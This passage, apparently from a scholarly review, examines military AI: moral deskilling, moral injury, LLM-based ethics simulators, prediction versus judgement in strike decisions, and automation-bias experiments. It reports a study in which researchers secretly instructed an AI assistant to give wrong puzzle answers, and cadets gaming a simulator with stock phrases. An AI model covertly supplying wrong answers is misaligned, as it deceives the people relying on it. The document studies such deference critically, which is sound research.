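The disagreement narrows if military virtue is ordinary virtue plus knowledge of war. A compassionate person who doesn't know what a large bomb does to a street will not know what to be careful about. Hovd accepts that good people may need new practical skills and a grasp of the situation to act well in war. The remaining dispute is whether they can get these from training or only from making the decisions. The snipers probably needed no practice in war to know that they shouldn't shoot a small child, but a commander who must decide how much danger to bystanders is acceptable to destroy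 a missile launcher probably does need some.

Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that distance from the battlefield can help. Drone pilots need less physical courage, but fear, pain and anger are less likely to distort their judgement, and they gain experience with every decision. Biggar calls them "differently skilled, not de-skilled". This is a fair answer to people who worry about distance, but it doesn't answer Vallor's worry about delegation, because Biggar's pilots still decide for themselves.

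### When the institution changes

Hovd doesn't reject the idea of moral deskilling, but expects to find it in institutions. What a good officer can achieve depends on the organisation's rules, roles and tools. Hovd compares this to basketball in 1951, when the American professional league widened the lane in front of the basket. This made very tall players like George Mikan less dominant, although they were as tall and able as before. Similarly, new technology can change what an army does so much that its officers' moral abilities no longer fit the job.

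On this view, moving ethical knowledge from soldiers to procedures or software does little harm, as long as the institution as a whole still has it. The danger comes when the institution can suddenly do much more than its members know how to judge. Hovd's example is the American drone campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Drones reduced the expense, staffing and political risk of air strikes, so the United States could carry out more of them. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that drones were not unlawful in themselves and that American forces had used air strikes against enemy leaders since the Second World War. Hovd objects that this reasoning leaves out the scale of the strikes, and therefore the fear felt by civilians who live under armed drones.

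For this reason, Hovd expects moral deskilling among military leaders more than among operators, which seems a useful correction to Vallor. Every officer in a targeting cell could judge each strike well while nobody had the job of judging what thousands of strikes do to a country. More practice for the officers would not solve that problem, but giving someone the job might. Still, the drone campaign doesn't show that anyone lost an ability. American leaders may never have been good at judging the effects of so many strikes, or they may have understood the fear and accepted it.

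### Evidence for moral deskilling

In *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* (*Journal of Military Ethics*, 2023), Guha and Galliott take the question seriously but doubt that "deskilling" is the right concept for it. They also object that the debate confuses "the warrior" with "the soldier" and relies on a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons.

To say that soldiers are losing a moral skill implies that they had it. If most soldiers have always held back mainly because of orders, discipline and fear of punishment, automation would erode less skill than Vallor supposes. A fair comparison would be with real soldiers before automation, not with an ideal warrior who has a personal code of honour. The objection that the worry is speculative is weaker for decision-support systems, which armed forces now use every day, than for robots that fight on their own.

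Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, defends Vallor. He replies to Biggar that people who become "differently skilled" at a lower level have been deskilled. He replies to Guha and Galliott that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian work, such as nursing, and that it would be natural for the same to happen in armies. But a loss of technical skill in one profession doesn't show a loss of moral skill in another. A nurse who gets worse at reading a patient's pulse because a monitor does it may be just as good at seeing when a patient is frightened.

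Güneysu also sees early signs of moral deskilling in Gaza, where the Israeli military used AI to generate targets and Israeli soldiers mocked dead and grieving civilians. He acknowledges other possible causes, including the imbalance of power between the two sides, harsh rules for dealing with crowds, and the political climate in Israel. He says establishing how much of the dehumanisation comes from AI will take further research.

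Some of his examples fit his explanation badly. Soldiers filmed themselves demolishing buildings, in one case as a birthday present for a soldier's two-year-old daughter, but they were not supervising a machine that had taken over their decisions. If delegation erodes restraint, the erosion should appear first in the officers who approve the software's targets. Ringquist and Thompson discuss the same targeting systems and decline to say whether the leaders who used them suffered moral deskilling.

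This debate lacks direct evidence. Vallor and her defenders report no measurements of soldiers' moral judgement before and after they began to rely on a machine, and do not compare them with similar soldiers who did not. Their case rests on a theory of how people acquire virtue and on analogies with other skills. On the other side, Hovd and Biggar also have no measurements showing that moral skill survives such reliance.

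Researchers could switch off the software here too and give unfamiliar moral cases to officers who have used it for a year and to comparable officers who have not. Assessors who didn't know which group an officer belonged to would score what each one noticed and how well they explained their decision. Scoring would be difficult because if the answer key tested only knowledge of the law, Scharre's team would lose marks for missing a lawful target.

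### Sparing soldiers from moral injury

The practice that might build soldiers' moral skill can also do them lasting damage. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025) describes moral injury as damage to a person's conscience after they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. It can lead to shame, loss of trust in others, and suicide. Clinicians usually distinguish it from post-traumatic stress disorder, in which fear plays a larger part.

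In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar ask whether armed forces should replace soldiers with autonomous weapons to prevent moral injury. They treat moral injury as a deterioration of character, which makes it directly comparable with moral deskilling. A soldier who kills may be harmed by violating their conscience, while one who never has to decide may not develop the judgement that a conscience needs. Alexander reads them as saying that replacement is ethically imperative, but they are more cautious in their abstract, where they warn of "problematic trade-offs" for military virtue.

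Alexander doubts that autonomous weapons would protect soldiers from moral injury. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of their own will still feel terrible, and a commander bears a moral burden for what their troops do out of sight. Soldiers may also become attached to machines. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names, and some held something like a funeral when one was destroyed. An operator could therefore feel responsible for a wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon.

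According to Alexander, no one has data on this yet, so the closest evidence comes from drone crews. In *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, Enemark treats drone operators as moral agents whom killing can injure. Alexander cites a study by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber that found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of manned aircraft in rates of mental health diagnoses, including post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety. This suggests that physical distance gives little protection. But these diagnoses are not the same as moral injury, and drone pilots make the decision to fire, which an autonomous weapon would take from them.

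If moral injury became rarer after an army adopted autonomous weapons, that could be because soldiers had less to regret or because they had stopped noticing what they ought to regret. A soldier who approves a wrongful strike and feels nothing has avoided moral injury, but may be the kind of person Vallor fears automation will produce. Interpreting figures on moral injury would therefore also require some test of moral judgement.

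### Practice without victims

Soldiers could instead practise difficult decisions in simulators, without hurting anyone. Vallor doubts that this would work, because she thinks simulations probably lack the richness of real situations and the moral gravity that produces genuine virtue. In war, she writes in the 2015 paper, success and failure have moral consequences that last a lifetime.

She is right that nobody can fully reproduce this pressure, but low stakes also make it easier to learn. An instructor can stop an exercise, ask a cadet to explain a choice, and run the same case again with one fact changed, none of which is possible in a real attack. A simulator also has less to achieve if Hovd is right that soldiers already have ordinary compassion. Training would then only have to teach them how to apply it in war, which is much easier than creating it from nothing.

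*Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* describes an attempt to provide such training. Over a semester, officer cadets at Hungary's Ludovika University of Public Service used "Major Plato", a simulation that runs on a large language model. It gave them difficult military decisions, then presented consequences or counterarguments. The cadets kept having to decide with incomplete and contradictory information, and a simulated staff sometimes helped them and sometimes only appeared to.

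Many cadets learned to give the system what it seemed to reward. They used stock phrases about proportionality and necessity that didn't fit the case, or chose the restrained option but could not properly explain why. Some preferred to send in machines to protect their own troops even when this put civilians at greater risk. Other cadets reasoned more thoroughly over the semester, and several referred to the simulation when explaining their decisions in later field exercises.

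This is weak evidence that simulated practice can carry over to other settings. It comes from the cadets' own explanations and their instructors' observations, and without a comparison group, the same cadets might have improved in an ordinary ethics course. They may also behave differently in war than in a field exercise. The cadets who copied the expected phrases show that a simulator can teach people to sound restrained without making them so. To counter this, the article recommends that instructors grade cadets on their reasons instead of on whether they agree with the AI, and that a human instructor lead the discussion afterwards.

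## Judgement: deciding what matters, as opposed to predicting what will happen

A commander's judgement may weaken without practice, but there is also an economic argument that machines will make it more valuable. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) conclude that people will become more important in war as armed forces rely more on AI. If they are right, delegation raises the value of judgement in at least one way, contrary to what critics fear.

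The argument depends on separating prediction from judgement, which people usually do together. Prediction means filling in missing information, whether or not it concerns the future, so software that labels a blurred shape as a missile launcher is predicting. Judgement means weighing outcomes. Lindsay's later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but the decision also depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying the umbrella.

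*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an old story about the Vietnam War, which it calls apocryphal. Staff feed a computer their data on the war, ask when they will win, and return after the weekend to find a card that reads "You won in 1965." The article treats the story as a warning about generalising from past data. It also shows how easily people confuse judgement with prediction, because even a computer with perfect data would have needed someone to define winning.

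### Why cheaper prediction could raise the value of judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument has six steps:

1. A decision needs data, prediction, judgement and action.
2. Recent AI makes prediction better, faster and cheaper.
3. When something gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it.
4. People use predictions together with data and judgement, so good data and clear judgement become more valuable.
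5. War makes both hard to get, because information is unreliable and people disagree about aims.
6. Armed forces that rely more on AI therefore depend more on people who can supply them.

The third step uses the economic idea of complements, which are goods that people use together. Cheaper bread, for example, expands the market for butter. Substitutes are goods that replace each other, so cheaper bread might shrink the market for crackers. One technology can complement some people's work and substitute for other people's. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) point out in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* that spreadsheets made accountants and analysts far more productive but replaced the bookkeepers' work of recalculating figures by hand. Spreadsheets therefore made accountants and analysts more valuable, but not bookkeepers.

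Goldfarb and Lindsay's earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), finds the same pattern in military history. Machines took over much of the moving and firing, and later much of the information gathering. Armies then needed larger headquarters and better-educated staff to make sense of the information. The smaller staffs reported with Maven suggest that AI may break this pattern, at least in the number of people needed.

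The essay sorts military tasks by how much good data there is and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon misidentifies a target |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

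The Minab school strike belongs in the top right, because the record was out of date but the judgement that a school should be spared was easy. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote the essay before language models could draft campaign plans, so machines may now do well at some tasks it reserves for people. The essay's two questions are still useful for any task, because a better model does not by itself correct a false record or settle a disagreement about aims.

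### The price of a wrong strike

The arithmetic of a single strike shows where judgement comes in. Let *p* be the probability that a vehicle is hostile, *B* the value of a correct strike and *C* the cost of a wrong one, with holding fire worth zero. The expected value of striking is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is above zero only if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a correct strike has a value of 1 and a wrong one has a value of −9, the commander should strike only when *p*, the probability that the strike is correct, exceeds 0.9. If a wrong strike has a value of −99, the threshold rises to 0.99.

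Suppose software accurately gives each of a hundred vehicles a 0.95 probability of being hostile, so 95 are hostile and 5 are not. Count each hostile vehicle destroyed as a gain of 1 and each vehicle wrongly destroyed as a loss of *C*. A commander who sets *C* at 9 would strike them all, because the result is 95 − 45 = 50. A commander with identical software who sets *C* at 99 would not, because the result is 95 − 495 = −400. More imagery could show which vehicles are hostile, but the commanders would still have to decide how many wrongly destroyed vehicles to accept in order to stop 95 hostile ones.

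Setting *B* also takes judgement. If the hostile vehicles are about to fire on a town, a correct strike saves lives there as well. Raising *B* from 1 to 11, with *C* still at 99, brings the threshold back down to 0.9. Choosing *B* means predicting how many people in the town would die and judging how much their lives count against those of people in a wrongly identified vehicle.

Whoever sets the firing threshold makes this judgement, even without thinking about it. A threshold of *t* implies that a wrong strike is *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a correct one is good. An engineer who sets a weapon to fire at 0.8 because that seems a sensible round number has in effect decided that the ratio is only four to one.

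Enemies can interfere with all of these numbers. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect them to poison data, invent tactics that are new to the software, and present targets that are morally harder to attack. Parking launchers next to schools raises *C*, and using decoys makes *p* wrong. If only 80 of the hundred vehicles labelled 0.95 are hostile, striking them all with *C* at 9 is worth 80 − 180 = −100, when the commander expected a gain of 50.

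Someone therefore has to decide whether to believe the machine. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect even junior soldiers to do this, and they count it among the reasons people will matter more. But assessing whether a source is reliable is largely prediction, and other software may get better at it. The same goes for collecting data and repairing systems, which they also expect to keep people busy. Their case for people is stronger where it rests on choosing *B* and *C*.

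### When prediction and judgement compete

More accurate predictions can also make judgement matter less. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a bank that checks card payments for fraud. If the bank knows that a payment is fraudulent, it refuses the payment. It needs to know how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer or to pay a thief only when it is unsure. Similarly, if *p* were always 0 or 1, every positive *B* and *C* would lead to the same orders.

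They explore this with a model of a person choosing between a safe action and a risky one. The person knows what the safe action is worth, but has to think to find out what the risky one is worth in each possible situation. In an example with invented numbers, there are two equally likely situations, and the safe action is always worth 0. The risky action is worth either 1 or −2 in each situation, with even chances, and for now thinking takes no effort.

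A person who doesn't use judgement should play safe, because the risky action is worth −0.5 on average. Perfectly predicting the situation doesn't help, since the person still doesn't know what the risky action would be worth in it. A person with judgement but no prediction takes the risk only if it is better than playing safe in both situations. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average result is 0.25. A person with both takes the risk whenever it is better in the situation at hand, which raises the average to 0.5. Prediction therefore adds 0.25 with judgement and nothing without it, so the two are complements here.

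The result changes when thinking takes time. If thinking is quick enough, people can work through both situations in advance, and a prediction mainly saves them the effort. Prediction and judgement are then substitutes, because each improvement in judgement makes prediction less useful. If thinking is so slow that nobody bothers, prediction is useless again. Agrawal and colleagues' model therefore supports the bread-and-butter argument when judgement is hard but people still exercise it. That seems to describe a good military staff with time to think. A rushed staff may not think at all, and its default action in a war may be to strike.

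Agrawal and colleagues also speculate that machines could handle both the most common situations and the rarest, leaving people the cases in between. People already know the best response in common situations, and in the rarest they have nothing better than a rule of thumb, which a machine can also apply. This conflicts with the table, which gives people the advantage where data are sparse and judgement is difficult, although Goldfarb is an author of both works. A nuclear alert shows the problem with leaving every rare case to a rule. The rule may be as good on average as anybody's guess, but one failure could be so disastrous that people would want the chance to depart from it.

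### Calculating and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, drew a similar distinction between deciding and choosing in a 1976 book, before economists took up the subject. According to Just Tech's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a calculation that someone can program, while choosing requires judgement, which can include emotions and other non-mathematical factors. In the vehicle example, comparing *p* with the threshold is deciding, and setting *B* and *C* is choosing.

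The University of St Andrews lecture notes *Computer Power and Human Reason* stress that Weizenbaum objected to some uses of AI and did not deny that AI was possible. They mention his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but felt that a moral objection was not enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. The scientists turned a moral question into a choice between weapons without a computer's help.

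According to Just Tech, Weizenbaum argued that computers should not make important decisions because they will always lack compassion and wisdom. Someone could dispute that claim as machines improve, but there are other reasons to accept his conclusion about what people ought to delegate. For example, citizens can dismiss or prosecute a commander who makes a terrible choice, but they can't do this to software.

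In his 2019 book *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes judgement from "reckoning", the calculation at which computers excel. He defines judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and suited to the situation at hand. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, a review in Philosophy Now, likens this to practical wisdom.

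Goldfarb and Lindsay's economic definition of judgement requires much less than Smith's. An officer who sets *C* at zero out of contempt for the people nearby would meet it, but would show no judgement in Smith's sense. Easier prediction may therefore make it more important to choose *C* well, without making anybody more likely to do so.

Smith also holds that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to judgement. That claim was about the machines of 2019, and applying it to those of 2026 requires new evidence. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, raises an objection that does not depend on the date. Smith's idea of judgement is highly idealised, so it may be a good standard for genuine intelligence without telling anyone when to use AI. A tired officer might not meet that standard either. Pamuk thinks that deciding which tasks call for judgement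 and which for calculation is a political question, and notes that people worried about calculation displacing judgement before AI existed.

### Values fixed in advance

The person who supplies *B* and *C* need not be there when the weapon fires. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that if someone can say precisely which action to take under which conditions, a machine can apply that one judgement to many cases. This encourages organisations to concentrate decisions at the top. They draw a comparison with medicine, where some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, so a developer can build the choice into the software and the doctor has little to add. But with diabetes or depression, the right treatment depends on the patient, so the doctor still has to judge each case.

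Fixing values in advance lets commanders and lawyers argue about *C* for weeks, write down the answer and apply it evenly, which an officer under fire cannot do. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI designed only to advise.

They also expect people who cannot keep up with fast software to change its settings without permission, for instance by letting it make more decisions on its own. If an operator lowers the firing threshold from 0.99 to 0.9 to clear a backlog, the assumed harm of a wrong strike falls from 99 times the benefit of a correct one to 9 times. The operator may see this as managing the workload and not realise that it is a decision about how much strangers' lives are worth.

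Fixed values can also go out of date. Suppose a commander sets *C* at 9 during heavy fighting, and two weeks later diplomats are close to a ceasefire that a single wrong strike could wreck. The right value of *C* may now be 99 or more, but the software will keep recommending strikes at 0.95 until somebody changes the setting. Any officer who knows about the talks could see the problem, but may lack the authority or time to act on it, depending on how the army has arranged the work.

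Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* raises a related problem for the US Army, which prides itself on letting junior commanders decide for themselves. If commanders at every level use AI to inform their decisions, the Army could end up centralising command inside "an imperfect model". A captain and a general could then both act on priorities that neither of them chose.

### Machines that propose plans

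Even where a person makes the choice, prediction and judgement may not stay separate. Johnson (2022) expects the line between them to blur into a continuum from the machine's analysis to the human's decision. In a summary for CSIS, Johnson thinks that mental bias, politicised intelligence and the rush to use AI before a rival does will probably prevent training, wargames and recruitment from keeping the two apart. Kahn likewise writes that AI pushes "elements of judgment" deeper into the system.

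Language models blur the line between prediction and judgement. If a staff asks one for three courses of action, each plan will include goals, an order of priority and some idea of acceptable losses. The commander then receives proposals for *B* and *C* as well as *p*. Software could also estimate a commander's values from past orders. If a commander approved every strike with *p* at 0.92 or above and refused every one at 0.90 or below, the threshold is about 0.91, which implies that the commander considers a wrong strike about ten times as bad as a correct one is good. In 2018 Agrawal and colleagues assumed that AI could not work out human values like this beyond simple experiments. Their model depends on that assumption to reserve judgement for people, and the assumption looks much weaker now.

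It is therefore risky to defend human judgement by saying that machines can't exercise it. A better defence is that a machine's estimate of what the commander would decide is only a prediction. The commander may want to change course, and has to answer for the order either way. This explains why a person should have the final say, but it doesn't show that the person will choose better than the machine.

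Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argue that machines lack the ability to command. Machine learning, they say, works by induction, which generalises from past cases, while command requires abduction, which finds the best explanation for what is happening. Suppose an enemy brigade's radios fall silent. Induction might show that silence preceded an attack seven times out of ten. A commander using abduction would ask whether this brigade has withdrawn, has lost its equipment or is pretending to have gone. Hunter and Bowen say that more data and computing power cannot turn induction into abduction.

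Hunter and Bowen may be right about the two kinds of logic, but that doesn't settle what a machine can do. Current language models readily produce rival explanations, whatever kind of logic they use, and testing them against staff officers would show how good they are. Hunter and Bowen's argument is also about working out what is going on, which is closer to prediction than to judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. Even if a machine could do abduction perfectly, that would not settle how bad a wrong strike would be.

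Plans are harder to check than predictions. If software gives each of a hundred vehicles a 0.95 probability of being hostile, inspectors can later count how many were. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* argues that reliability is a reasonable standard for software that classifies objects, but a poorer one for software that generates plans under uncertainty. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) proposes assessing people and machines together, by whether a system makes the battlefield easier to understand, supports sound reasoning and improves decisions through feedback.

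The first of these tests could be hard to pass. An essay in War on the Rocks that favours using advanced AI in command warns that commanders may become agents of the AI's "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies". A commander who can't follow a plan may agree with its goal and never find out what the plan gives up to reach it.

### Tidy plans with no priorities

A plan that everybody understands can also hide a choice about what matters most. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026) draws on Denzel's work as a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, where planners used language models in their work, mostly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Maven. Denzel found that the models helped them quickly and easily produce competent plans, with evenly weighted objectives and long lists of tasks. Such plans look finished, so a staff can present one before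 anybody has decided which objectives matter most.

Suppose a headquarters has ten air-defence batteries and two ports to protect, and a port needs eight batteries to withstand an attack. Giving each port five would leave both too weakly defended, even though the split looks fair. To save one port, the commander has to expose the other and take the blame if it burns. More analysis might show which port handles more fuel, but the commander would still have to judge whether the fuel matters more than the people who live near the other port.

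Denzel says staffs already liked balanced plans before AI, but writing a plan used to take so much work that planners had to dwell on the hard parts. Now they can skip them. Denzel has seen staffs accept a model's coherent recommendations as a substitute for a decision, even though everyone agreed that judgement cannot be automated.

The same tools helped the staff find where a decision was needed. The planners asked the models to describe the headquarters' mission, and each description was coherent but favoured one of the command's roles at the expense of others. Rewriting took little effort, so the planners could try many descriptions and see where each one failed. In the end they recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own mission and priorities. Denzel wants planners to present several rival plans to a commander and show where each fails, instead of recommending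 one that seems complete.

This is one planner's account of one headquarters, and nobody compared its plans with those of a staff working without AI. A model can also produce a ranking on request, so Denzel's statement that AI cannot rank what should prevail is too strong if taken literally. But Denzel's main point is that priorities are not in the data and someone with authority has to set them. If that is right, a better model would make the problem worse, because its plans would be more convincing and the missing decision harder to notice.

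### Important to whom?

If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, judgement will become more valuable in the economic sense: a little more of it would improve results by more than before. People may still not teach it, pay for it or respect those who have it. The US Army, for example, shortened Patriot crews' training when the crews needed more. A company that needs a scarce ability can offer higher wages and soon see whether profits rise, but armed forces mostly promote their own people and may not know for years whether a general judged a war well.

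Goldfarb and Lindsay say that armed forces will need better-educated people who also understand the technology. They say that the "strategic corporal", General Charles Krulak's term for a junior leader whose actions can have political consequences, must now also be a talented hacker. Johnson doubts that training and recruitment can relieve the pressure on these junior leaders. Goldfarb and Lindsay also warn that when many people share responsibility for a judgement, in effect nobody is responsible for it.

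Judgement can also gain value overall while most people get less chance to use it. If fifty officers decide a thousand strikes one at a time, each makes about twenty judgements. If one commander sets *B* and *C* for all thousand, that commander's judgement matters much more, and the fifty officers only check that the software is running. Johnson describes a similar danger in "tactical generals", who can follow a battle live from far away and are tempted to run it themselves. Junior officers then miss the experience of making difficult decisions, which they will need if an enemy cuts their communications. One of the fifty officers may also later have to set *B* and *C* for a thousand strikes, with as little experience as Vallor's supervisor.

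## Deference: whether people still judge after a machine has advised them

The economic case for human judgement assumes that people still judge for themselves after a machine gives them a prediction. They may instead adopt the machine's answer. An officer who approves every target on a list has formally decided each time, but may not have weighed anything.

Researchers call undue deference to machines automation bias, and it produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by approving a strike on a lorry that the software has labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, for instance by leaving an old database entry unchecked. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

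Following a machine's wrong advice once doesn't prove automation bias. Suppose an analyst working alone identifies 7 vehicles in 10 correctly, the software identifies 9 in 10, and the analyst can't tell which of its answers are wrong. The analyst does best by following the software every time, and will then make one error of commission (acting on wrong advice) in every ten decisions. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, therefore define automation bias as relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. Counting errors is much easier than working out how much reliance was warranted, so a high error count may partly reflect sensible trust.

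### Why reliable machines get less scrutiny

People seem to check a machine less the better it works. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

The time checking takes may explain this. If each check takes ten minutes, an officer who checks everything will find an error about every 100 minutes when the software is wrong one time in ten, but only about every 167 hours when it is wrong one time in a thousand. In the second case, the officer will also have seen so few errors that the next one may be hard to recognise, much as Bainbridge's operators got little practice at handling faults.

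Better software can still reduce the number of errors that get through. Suppose the old version gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and the officer catches 8, so 2 get through. If a new version gets only 1 wrong and the officer stops checking, 1 gets through. But if the new version gets 5 wrong and the officer, now more trusting, catches only 2, 3 get through. A modest improvement in the software can therefore let more errors through if it leads people to check much less carefully.

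### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

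People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received a recommendation. When the recommendation came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. It was 20% among people with the least background, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. On their reading, beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot trust it about the right amount.

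But the curve only shows who changed their minds, and the advice was as likely to be right as wrong, so the curve can't show whether 20% is too little trust or 25% too much. The accuracy figures are better evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

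Most participants were also not very good at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to their first answer. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores, which seems a reasonable response to their own performance.

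### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide to its wings and tail.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
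|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimates are about twice the raw rates, mainly because they have a different denominator. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, which should give about 524 easier rounds with advice. The actual number was 516, so the raw rates appear to cover all of these rounds, including those where the advice was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. The adjusted estimates cover only the rounds with wrong advice, which were about half. Doubling the raw rates gives 7.8% and 18.0%, so adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI changed the estimates very little.

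The same arithmetic makes the figures for algorithm aversion doubtful. If the advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, the cadets "rejected" it in 229 of them, or nearly nine times out of ten. It is hard to believe that they distrusted AI that much. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so in many of the 229 rounds the cadets had probably already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. Their conclusion that both groups were more prone to aversion than to automation bias is therefore unreliable.

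The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing. They also paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the adviser was. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when they read that it was still in training, while civilians changed theirs 11.7% and 11.4% of the time.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the gap between the cadets and the civilians, though they say they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the role of AI exposure, because people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice after adjustment for group. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five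 rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets received a little course credit for taking part and may have tried harder. The civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and the cadets took it three years later.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public could stand in for the military personnel who do this kind of work. The cadets' results suggest that it can't, which is good news for armed forces. But the test did not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. Everyone also had to answer before seeing the advice, which probably made them less likely to defer. An officer using Maven may see the software's yellow box before forming an opinion about what is inside it.

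### Asking a chatbot first

People seem to defer much more when they can ask a machine before they think. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, most of whom took part online, using seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In a famous puzzle of this type, 5 machines make 5 parts in 5 minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines would need to make 100 parts. Many say 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5 minutes.

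Participants could consult an AI assistant that ran on GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not. Those with the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

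Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. Their measure can't fully separate the two, because anyone who followed a wrong answer counts as having surrendered, including someone who read the assistant's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

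The 79.8% rate of following also includes people who would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Participants without the assistant answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Accuracy rose to 71.0% on puzzles where the assistant was right and fell to 31.5% where it was wrong. Its errors therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which is a serious loss but far smaller than the rate of following suggests.

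On average, people with the assistant got about 51% of the puzzles right, slightly more than people without it, although the assistant was wrong roughly half the time. On these figures, people would do as well with the assistant as without it if it were right on only about 36% of the puzzles. A commander should worry more that people did not notice when the assistant was failing. Those with it rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for those without it, and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers increased.

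The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On a puzzle without the assistant, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people with the time limit were no more likely to follow wrong advice: they followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people without a limit.

When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found more surrender relative to offloading under time pressure, although the estimate was very imprecise. Time pressure mainly changed what happened when people rejected the assistant's wrong answer. They overrode it and got the puzzle right only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than usual, and more often replaced it with another wrong answer. If officers respond the same way, a rushed reviewer may be just as willing to overrule the software but less able to work out what is true.

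In the third experiment, 238 people earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for a group without money or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave did not test money and feedback separately.

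Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, describes AI in a summary for managers as a third mode of thinking, as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation. Seven trick puzzles can't support a claim that broad. An officer who knows a region has more knowledge to check the software's advice against than a participant seeing a puzzle for the first time, and more reason to care about the answer. But nobody tells the officer right after a strike whether the target was correct.

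### The *Vincennes* and Lavender

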